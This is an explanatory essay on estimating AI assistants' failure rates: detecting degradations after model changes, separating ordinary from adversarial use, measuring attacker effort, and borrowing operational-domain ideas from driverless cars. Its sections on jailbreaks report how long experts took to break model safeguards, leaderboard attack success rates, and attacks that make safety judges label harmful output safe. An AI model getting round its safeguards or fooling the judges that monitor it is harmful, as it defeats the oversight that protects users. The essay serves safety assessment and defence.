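A model's replies can get worse even when a company asks its supplier for a fixed version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models.

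- From 5 August 2025, the routing sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic spread the load made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.
- At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word exposed a compiler fault that sometimes discarded the most probable one.

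About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The share of requests misrouted was much lower, because each person sends many. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, so the misrouting was concentrated on particular users. On Amazon's platform the misrouted share of requests never exceeded 0.18 per cent, so anyone estimating a model's failure rate has to specify which service runs it.

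Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from ordinary variation and didn't start investigating until late August. It corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault appeared. Its benchmarks and safety tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

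### How long it takes to notice

Suppose the assistant's failure probability rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The company wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. If it knows the old rate exactly, the number of conversations it has to judge is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

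For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, this gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645\times 0.01 + 0.842\times 0.01414)^2}{0.0001^2} \approx 80{,}000$$

In 80,000 conversations, the company would expect 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. The actual count varies by chance, so a smaller sample can't distinguish the two rates well enough.

The delay depends on how many conversations the company judges. Suppose it handles 4,000 a day and its staff can judge 500 of them.

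| Change in failure rate | Conversations to judge | Delay at 500 a day | Delay if it judges all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% to 3.6% | 435 | 1 day | 2.6 hours |
| 1.8% to 2.5% | 2,500 | 5 days | 15 hours |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 160 days | 20 days |
| 1 to 2 in a million | 8 million | 44 years | 5½ years |

At 500 judgements a day, the company would need 23 weeks to notice a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 10,000, and model versions don't last that long. The two versions Chen and colleagues studied were three months apart. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT covered four versions between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, the company might replace the model twice during the 23 weeks, and it would then be adding up failures from three different systems.

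In practice, the requirement is usually higher. If the company has to estimate the old rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 185,000 conversations from each period. The rate may also vary when nothing important has changed, as OpenAI found from week to week within one version of ChatGPT. A company that tests every week, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a stricter threshold for each test.

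The provider of the open chat assistant has far more traffic, but it can't have people read 80,000 conversations every week. If it used a model to judge failures, like the earlier one that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good replies, it would need about 860,000 verdicts to notice the same doubling. If a new version's writing style made the judge flag slightly more good replies, that could look like a doubling too.

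The arithmetic also helps explain Anthropic's delay. If the billing assistant had the same fault, and misrouted conversations failed three times as often as usual, misrouting 0.8 per cent of conversations would raise the overall failure rate from 1.8 to about 1.83 per cent. The company would have to judge 1.3 million conversations to notice. Misrouting 16 per cent would raise the rate to 2.4 per cent, and judging about 3,600 conversations would be enough.

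Looking for changes that could cause failures is often quicker than waiting for the failures. If questions about roaming rise from 10 to 12 per cent of the total, the company can detect this by sorting about 1,500 conversations by topic, without judging any replies. It knows the date of its own tariff change in advance. Changes at the supplier are harder to see, but a simple program can check every reply for Thai characters. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use.

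### What evidence survives a change

A change rarely makes all of the evidence worthless.

| Change | What the company can keep | What it needs to do again |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of question | Results for the old kinds, with new weights | Tests of the new kind |
| A new tariff | The profile, and results for unaffected questions | The answer key and tests for affected questions |
| A new model | The profile, test conversations and answer key | Failure counts, and a check of the judge on the new replies |
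| New instructions, filters, retrieval or routing | The same as for a new model | Failure counts, unless a comparison shows that replies are equivalent |
| A new judge or scoring rule | The stored conversations | The verdicts |

The profile may not survive if the new system can do something new, such as issue refunds.

Old failure counts can still support a claim about a new version if there is reason to think it is no worse. *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a conservative Bayesian method for doing this. As a simple illustration, suppose a long record makes the company 95 per cent sure that the old version fails at most once in 100,000 conversations, and it is 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15 per cent, so the company can be at least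 85 per cent sure that the new version also fails at most once in 100,000 conversations. The formula for conservative Bayesian inference then gives how many failure-free tests the company needs to be 95 per cent sure of a weaker claim, that the new version fails at most once in 10,000 conversations.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Confidence carried over | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
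| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 85% | 13,400 |
| 80% | 75% | 20,500 |
| 60% | 55% | 30,500 |

Without earlier evidence, the simple bound requires about 30,000. The old record therefore saves a lot of work only if the company has strong reason to think the new version is no worse on its own customers' questions. The mixed results for GPT-4 show why a supplier's claim of general improvement isn't enough.

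The company can better judge whether its old estimate holds for the new version by replaying old conversations with both versions. If the two give the same advice in 9,000 out of 10,000 conversations, only the other 1,000 can account for a difference in their failure rates. The company then has to judge 2,000 replies instead of 20,000, provided it can reliably tell when differently worded replies give the same advice.

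### Giving a claim an expiry date

Zhao recommends that each reliability claim name the versions of the service and the judge, the users it covers, a review date, and the changes that require an earlier reassessment. Between full assessments, the company would rely on lighter monitoring. For the billing assistant, the changes that require early reassessment could include any new model or instructions, any tariff change, and a shift of more than two percentage points in the share of any type of question.

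The company can work out a review date from how fast its questions change. Suppose its upper confidence bound is 2.1 per cent, 0.4 percentage points below its limit. Suppose also that the total variation distance grows by 1.6 points a month, roughly the pace of ChatGPT's 19 points in a year, and that the failure rates of any two types of question differ by at most 10 points. The overall rate can then rise by at most 1.6 × 0.10, or 0.16 points a month, so the margin would last two and a half months. The claim expires earlier if a new tariff starts or the supplier withdraws the model before then. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept its fixed versions available for only a few months.

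The provider of the open chat assistant can't set a date in this way for everything the assistant might say, because nobody knows when facts about football clubs, medicines and chief executives will change. The provider can set a date for narrower claims, such as how often the assistant shows one user's conversation to another, because what counts as that kind of failure doesn't depend on current events.

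## Allowing for people who search for failures

Suppose the phone company finds that its assistant reveals another customer's details in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations. This is an average over the questions customers happen to ask, $\sum_x P(x)F(x)$. An adaptive adversary, who adjusts each attempt to the system's responses, isn't bound by the operational profile $P$. An adversary who has found the best input succeeds with probability

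$$\max_x F(x)$$

no matter how rarely ordinary customers send that input.

Two assistants can have the same average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but fail in very different ways. The first might always reveal the details when it receives one odd kind of request, which appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and never reveal them otherwise. The second might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing them in any conversation, whatever the request. Ordinary customers would notice no difference. But an attacker who discovers the odd request can make the first assistant fail every time, while no choice of request makes the second more likely to fail. Real models probably lie between these extremes. In Kim and colleagues' maths experiments, failures were highly concentrated on particular inputs, which is the worse case for security.

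### Repeated attempts

An assistant that fails at random is still vulnerable to anyone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

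A program that sends one message a second makes 10,000 attempts in under three hours. The company can limit how many messages each account sends, but this does little against someone with many accounts.

Attackers can also learn from their failures. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) describe an attacker who guesses passwords and never repeats a guess. If there are 10,000 possible passwords, her first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, but after 9,000 failures her next guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over her first 5,000 guesses, she has a 50 per cent chance of getting in, compared with 39 per cent for someone who forgets which passwords have failed. She could also sell her list of failed guesses to another attacker. A language model may reveal more than a password prompt does, since its replies can show how close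 an attempt came to succeeding.

Littlewood and colleagues think security never has a fixed operational profile, because attackers give up on ideas that don't work and invent new ones that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. They add that security may differ from reliability less than it seems to, because ordinary use also produces inputs that the owner could have anticipated but didn't. They still treat security as a matter of probability. But an assessor can't assume that past attacks are a random sample of future ones, and forecasts that extrapolate from tested queries to rarer failures rely on a similar assumption.

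### One weakness in every copy

Suppose 4 of the company's 4,000 conversations a day are hostile, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of extracting another customer's details. The company should expect one such breach about every seven years. If somebody then publishes a request that works nine times out of ten, the same four conversations a day will cause between three and four breaches a day, about 9,000 times as many, and publication will probably attract more attackers. Every other company that uses the model in a similar way may have the same problem on the same day, because all copies share the same weights.

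A good record can't be used to predict a surge in failures after someone publishes a weakness, because it covers only conversations from before the discovery. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, with some weaknesses, many more breaches take little effort after the first, so breaches come in clusters. A failure rate averaged over several years would be too high for the period before the discovery and far too low for the days after publication.

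A shared weakness can also cause every customer to lose the service. Before Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in 2026, government bodies, outside organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time, and that the government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

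The weakness seems to have been minor. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, many less capable models could find the software flaws that Fable 5 had identified for the Amazon researchers. But a billing assistant running on Fable 5 would have failed on every demand for 18 days, however low its measured failure rate.

Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also rejects more harmless requests. If each attempt still had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would more likely than not succeed within 100 attempts. Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

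### Measuring effort instead of time

A system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a deliberate breach, so the time since the last breach is poor evidence of how well it would resist an attack. A list of its safeguards isn't enough evidence either. The official security ratings of the early 1990s recorded which protections a system had, and a system with a higher rating wasn't necessarily harder to break into.

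Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the time to the next failure with the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. If $E$ is that effort, the security of the system is described by

$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

which is the probability that it withstands an attack of size $e$. In the simplest model, every hour of attack has the same chance of success. A system that takes 20 hours to breach on average would then withstand a 7-hour attack with probability $e^{-7/20}$, or about 70 per cent. A hundred attackers who each spend one hour would be exactly as dangerous as one who spends a hundred hours.

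The paper calls this assumption about many attackers naive, and gives reasons to doubt that the chance of success stays constant. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as they continue. But they also learn about the system, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel, but only experiments could show this. Some systems may even be impossible to breach with any amount of effort, in which case the average effort needed for a breach has no finite value.

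Effort is also hard to measure. It combines money, time, skill and experience, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. An attacker can prepare by studying a different system, where the target's owner can't observe the work. Bribing an employee takes no time, and its chance of success depends on the size of the bribe. Someone who plants a hidden weakness during development does nearly all the work before the system is in use. The owner may also fail to notice some breaches. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, followed up with two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and rewards.

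Even with a perfect measure of effort, the company couldn't work out the number of breaches per year without knowing how much effort attackers will spend on its assistant. That depends partly on what they hope to gain.

### How long expert attackers need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measured how long its experts took to jailbreak two leading language models released six months apart. For its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the experts tried to get forbidden answers about biological weapons and similar dangers, and they found a universal jailbreak for both models. It took them 10 minutes of expert time for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

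This is good evidence that breaking the newer system took more work, but the ratio is easy to misread. The experts broke the older system using a weakness that was already public, whereas they had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. The 7 hours measure the time needed to discover that jailbreak, and if someone published it, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

The figure also comes from very few trials. Under the simple model with a constant chance of success per hour, a single breach after 7 hours gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 280 hours for the average effort. AISI's experts are more skilled than most attackers, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, but a more inventive or luckier expert could be quicker. AISI also warns that how readily a model answers may not indicate the real risk, because the answers could be wrong or too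 hard for a novice to use.

Results for one kind of request don't carry over to others. AISI found jailbreaks for every system it tested, usually much more easily for requests outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted. So the phone company can't assume that switching to a more capable model will improve resistance to attackers.

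FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured effort in money. According to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it tested each of four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts, all built from publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons.

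| Model | Successful random attacks | Successful expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

Random attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded 6 per cent of the time and expert-guided attacks 77 per cent, counting each attack once. The model and the success criterion were the same, so the failure rate depends mostly on who chose the inputs.

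Two models resisted all 1,500 attacks, which gives an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the success rate, but only for further attacks drawn from the same mix. FAR.AI describes its test as a floor because it covers only known techniques. The bound therefore doesn't apply to new ones, and the Amazon researchers had found a narrower way round Fable 5's safeguards only weeks earlier.

None of these figures measures the damage a successful attack would do. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a first common framework for rating the severity of attempts to get round cybersecurity safeguards. The ratings could help companies decide which weaknesses to deal with first, but they wouldn't predict how often attackers will use them.

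Measurements of how long it takes to develop a jailbreak can go out of date within days. In 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version.

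The attackers' tools change too. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this model succeeded in all 12 attempts, typically for $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Breaking into a network isn't the same as getting round a model's safeguards, and AISI tested the models without their public protections. But the result shows how quickly skilled work can become cheap. A claim that an attack would take an expert several weeks may soon mean little if a model can do the same work for a few hundred dollars.

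### When attacks confuse the failure judge

Researchers who test thousands of attacks usually rely on language models to judge which ones succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges' verdicts with people's verdicts on 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the judges were right less than 60 per cent of the time on average.

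The finding that judges do no better than a coin may not apply to everything a model writes. The researchers asked people to check only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out plain refusals that are easy to recognise. They also tested specialised judges and fairly small models, so the newest general models might judge better. But the flagged replies are the ones that testers report as successful attacks, and by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them, or 22 per cent, harmful.

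Repeated attempts make this problem worse. If an attacker makes 10,000 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful answer, the earlier judge, which wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of good replies, has a more than 99.99 per cent chance of flagging at least one. A tester who counts any flag as a success will then report that the attack worked. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for wrong flags.

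Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Collecting more flagged replies for each request helps. If each has an independent 22 per cent chance of being truly harmful, a tester needs 13 to be 95 per cent sure that at least one is. But some requests are harder to judge than others, so the errors aren't independent and 13 may not be enough. Having people read the flagged replies is safer.

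Judges can also miss real failures. The paper cites work by Li and colleagues in which some attacks made judges classify every harmful output as safe. An assessor therefore can't assume that the reported success rate is an overestimate. This is another reason for the phone company to have a simple program check for account numbers, provided the program also recognises disguised ones.

### Worst-case guarantees

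A proof that covers every input an attacker could choose would avoid both the sampling problem and the need to estimate effort. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers. A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Suppose a mathematical analysis shows that no score can change by more than $L$ per unit of change in the image, and that the winning label is ahead by a margin $m$. As the image changes, the winner's score can fall and a rival's can rise, each by at most $L$ per unit. No rival can therefore overtake the winner while the change is smaller than

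$$\frac{m}{2L}$$

With a margin of 0.4 and an $L$ of 2, the label stays the same for every change smaller than 0.1, however clever the attacker is. The original label may still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

This kind of guarantee doesn't cover free text. An attacker writing to a billing assistant can send anything, not just a slightly changed version of an approved message. There is also no good measure of how small a change is, because adding "not" changes only one word but can reverse the right answer, while a complete rewording may leave it the same. A classifier outputs a single label, so "the output didn't change" has an exact meaning. An assistant can word a good answer in many ways, and a proof that it never gives a bad one would need an exact definition of "bad".

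Researchers can sometimes prove a result for a limited set of changes, such as replacing words with listed synonyms. If each word in a 20-word message has five permitted versions, there are about 95 trillion possible messages, and a proof could cover all of them without testing each one. But the proof wouldn't cover words outside the list, which an attacker can use.

Limits enforced by the surrounding software are easier to guarantee. If the assistant has no means of issuing refunds, no message can make it issue one. If the software gives it only the logged-in customer's records, it can't reveal anyone else's unless the software has a fault or the data reached the model some other way. These guarantees don't cover what the assistant says, so an attacker may still get it to promise a refund.

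### Separate claims for ordinary and hostile use

An average failure rate is still useful. Most people who ask about a bill want the right answer, and the assistant can harm them by quoting the wrong price even when there is no attacker. For these customers, the average over ordinary use is the right figure. Zhao therefore wants reliability claims alongside security arguments.

A single failure rate for ordinary and hostile use can hide the failures that attackers cause. Suppose again that 4 of the company's 4,000 conversations a day are hostile, and that half of these now extract another customer's details. These two deliberate breaches a day add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate of serious failures, which hardly matters under a limit of 2.5 per cent. But if ordinary conversations cause such a disclosure only once in a million, the company would otherwise expect one about every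 250 days, so the attackers have made disclosures about 500 times as frequent.

The company could therefore make two claims. For ordinary use, it could say that at most 2.5 per cent of conversations end in a serious failure, at 95 per cent confidence. For hostile use, it could say that two experts spent 40 hours each on a named version and didn't obtain another customer's details. It should add the date, what access and tools the experts had, and whether they knew about every published weakness. The second claim doesn't include a percentage. The company would have to repeat the experts' test whenever the model, its safeguards or the tools available to attackers changed.

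The provider of the open chat assistant needs to make the same separation, but for a much wider range of attackers and targets. It can report how often the assistant gives ordinary users wrong medical advice, and separately how much work experts needed to get forbidden advice about weapons. A low rate of wrong medical advice is no reason to expect that the weapons advice is hard to get.

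## Restricting the conditions of use

When an assessor can't test everything a system might encounter, the company can limit its claims about the failure rate to an operational domain, the stated set of conditions under which people are meant to use the system. Engineers of self-driving cars, who call it an operational design domain, usually state the area, road types, weather, speeds and times of day for which they designed a vehicle. A domain might include city streets in Phoenix at up to 45 miles an hour, day or night, but exclude dense fog. If dense fog forms during a journey, the car must stop somewhere safe without a person's help.

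In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, explains how the car industry grades automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would do so under all conditions, and no such car exists. Providers offer open chat assistants much as a carmaker would offer a Level 5 car.

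Restricting use to a domain makes the failure rate easier to estimate by excluding demands that nobody has tested. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of the open assistant's use was of untested kinds, the assessor could say only that its failure rate lay between 1.4 and 31.4 per cent. If the provider limits the assistant to the tested kinds, the estimate is the 2 per cent measured on them. But the assistant then refuses 30 per cent of requests, and the estimate is right only if the assistant correctly identifies which requests to refuse.

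### The miles needed to match human drivers

Self-driving cars are the best test of this approach, because companies have run them within stated domains for years and people have driven the same streets. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The second column of the table uses the zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence. The third gives the distance needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing an improvement if the cars are 20 per cent better than people.

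| Human rate per 100 million miles, US, 2013 | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release.

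These figures are for cars that can drive anywhere. Kalra and Paddock note that a car limited to certain conditions needs a different human benchmark, which can make its safety harder to demonstrate. If people cause half as many deaths per mile in those conditions as they do nationally, the car needs 550 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as they are. Restricting the conditions makes the test miles more representative but doesn't necessarily reduce how many the developer needs.

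### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven almost as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's first figure. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic has held up, although fleets have grown far beyond the hundred cars they imagined. Waymo drove most of these miles while carrying the public, so they don't show that anyone could have proved the cars safe before release.

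The table compares Waymo's crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
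| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier peer-reviewed comparisons by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

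*Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. The second reduction is probably smaller because Waymo can't control the car behind.

Their study is the most useful check on Waymo's own figures. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. This estimate is based on 64 Waymo crashes, which gives an interval of about 59 to 75 per cent from chance alone. The researchers also had to judge which crashes to count, because companies had to report even minor scrapes. They read the crash descriptions and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported, which were 22 per cent of the 736 crashes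 across all companies.

In San Francisco, the measured reduction in crashes depends heavily on which crashes are counted. IIHS found 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The two studies cover different periods, but a car can also avoid most serious crashes and still have many minor ones. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35 per cent figure may reflect inconsistencies in deciding which crashes are reportable.

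### Choosing the human drivers

Human drivers also have different failure rates in different domains. On the kinds of streets and in the areas where Waymo operates, they are involved in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The average for Waymo's whole domain is 3.77. A fleet that drove only in Phoenix and crashed as often as people do there would therefore look 48 per cent safer than human drivers if an assessor compared it with that average.

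Waymo avoids this mistake by using local police records for passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways, and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because the US road-safety regulator estimates that people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. This correction is reasonable but uncertain, since reporting varies from place to place. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

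Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't correct for this because it has no figures for how far people drive at each hour.

It is harder to decide which drivers a driverless car should have to beat. The human average that Waymo uses for comparison includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA's title calls that bar "way too low". Waymo would also like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that over 25.3 million miles Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving newer vehicles with modern safety features. So better cars explain little of the difference, although the comparison doesn't separate good drivers from bad ones.

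The average is the right comparison for judging whether replacing present traffic with Waymo cars would reduce crashes, but a sober, careful person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo needs a different comparison.

### What the record can't yet show

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles it has driven. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than it has driven. It would take about 435 million miles if one death had occurred, and about 580 million if two had. The 95 per cent reduction in "serious injury or worse" is encouraging but not conclusive, because a system could be very good at avoiding crashes that break legs and less good at avoiding the rare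 ones that kill.

The figures also don't cover all the conditions Waymo might operate in next. They exclude freeways, where the company has driven only limited miles, and none of the five areas gets much snow. If Waymo opens in a snowy city, it can carry over some confidence in its methods, but it has no failure count for driving in snow.

Even within the domain, Waymo's crash record is an average over many versions of the software. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles between them would leave too few crashes for each. The average could hide a recent version that is somewhat worse, especially for rare outcomes. Waymo therefore uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is ready, and later checks that process against the crash record.

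### Failures inside the domain

In 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke the law by driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In December the company recalled its software to correct the fault. The cars were on ordinary streets in cities where Waymo operated, so an assessor who checked only the area, road type, weather and time of day would have found nothing wrong.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in the road, some at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. It said the power cut had caused a surge in these requests.

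A longer list of conditions would help with the two problems to different degrees. An operator can decide in advance to avoid a certain road or stop work when snow is forecast. But it can't keep buses out of a city, so the car has to handle them correctly whatever the list contains. The operator could make working traffic lights a condition of use, but then if the lights failed, every car in the area would leave its domain at once.

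The duty to stop safely is also harder to meet for a fleet. If one car in 100 needs help at any time, a fleet of 1,000 keeps about 10 remote workers busy. If half the cars need help at once, the fleet needs 500 workers. One car waiting at the kerb is a nuisance, but hundreds waiting at junctions can block an ambulance. An estimate that treats each journey as an independent demand would not account for many cars needing help at the same time.

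Crash rates capture little of either problem. Waymo counts collisions with its stopped cars, but the figures in the table don't include cars that pass a school bus without hitting anyone or cars that hold up traffic. The low injury rate is still evidence of safety, but it doesn't show whether the cars obey the law or keep the roads clear. Each of those requirements needs its own failure count.

### An operational domain for AI

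In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the idea from cars to AI in general. She argued that most assessments of AI cover a system's general properties but not where people will use it. For general-purpose models, she thinks the number of possible applications makes risk assessment "intractable". She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle.

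Her remedy is a separate risk assessment for each intended use, organised under five headings. The right-hand column gives examples for the billing assistant.

| Heading | What it covers | Billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Explaining phone bills |
| Users and agents | Everyone who uses, runs or supervises the system, or is affected by it | Customers, and staff who take over difficult cases |
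| Vector | The route by which a problem can enter or spread, such as data, the model or the interface | An outdated tariff page |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and similar features | Customers who write in Malay |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data or money | Account records |

Assessors go through combinations of these headings and look for hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm. They rate each hazard by severity and frequency, decide how to reduce it, and then rate it again. Khlaaf gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier whose training data included too few people with darker skin, so it might mistake their cancers for something harmless. She rates this hazard "critical" in severity and "probable" in frequency.

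The headings are good for finding hazards, but they don't limit use as a car's domain does. If the domain excludes snow, the operator knows to stop when it snows. Headings such as "disability" and "language" help the assessor identify which customers to think about. The phone company couldn't defend excluding disabled customers to make its assistant easier to assess, but it still has to write down which conditions it permits.

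Khlaaf also calls determining the probability of AI failures an open problem, because a model's design controls how it learns but not what it learns. An assessor can use her method to identify which failure rates to estimate, but still has to get the estimates from tests or records of use.

Her claim that risk is intractable without a domain is right about a single figure for everything a model might do, since nobody can list the demands, but it is too strong for some particular dangers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes recent work on whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon, without reference to any one product. An assessor can investigate that question before knowing who the customers are, but estimating how often the model will mislead them about their bills requires knowing much more about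 its use.

### A domain for the billing assistant

The phone company can fix many conditions through its software and its contracts.

| Condition | What the company can fix | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only logged-in private customers | Who is really typing, and what they already believe |
| Documents | Only current, approved policies | Questions that no policy answers |
| Actions | Answer or refer to staff, but never change the account | What the assistant promises in words |
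| Language | English and Spanish | Slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages |
| Subject | Bills and payments | Conversations that move to another subject |
| Hours | Only when staff can take over | A sudden rush of referrals |

The company knows the left-hand conditions before a conversation starts, so they resemble a car's area and road type. The customer's messages are more like the traffic. The company can forbid the assistant to discuss cancellations, but it can't prevent someone from asking "why was I charged for May when I left in April?", which is about both a bill and a cancellation.

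Customers also give false information, often by mistake, and restricting the conditions of use can't prevent this. A customer may say that a staff member promised a refund, or that they returned a phone on Tuesday. The company can tell the assistant to trust the account records over the customer, which works for a tariff or a payment date, but not when the records are wrong or the phone is still in the post.

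These invented figures illustrate what the company gains and loses by restricting the subjects the assistant handles. Suppose conversations about ordinary bills make up 80 per cent of use, and the assistant fails seriously in 0.5 per cent of them. Cancellations make up 12 per cent of use, with a serious failure rate of 4 per cent, and disputes make up 8 per cent, with a rate of 12 per cent.

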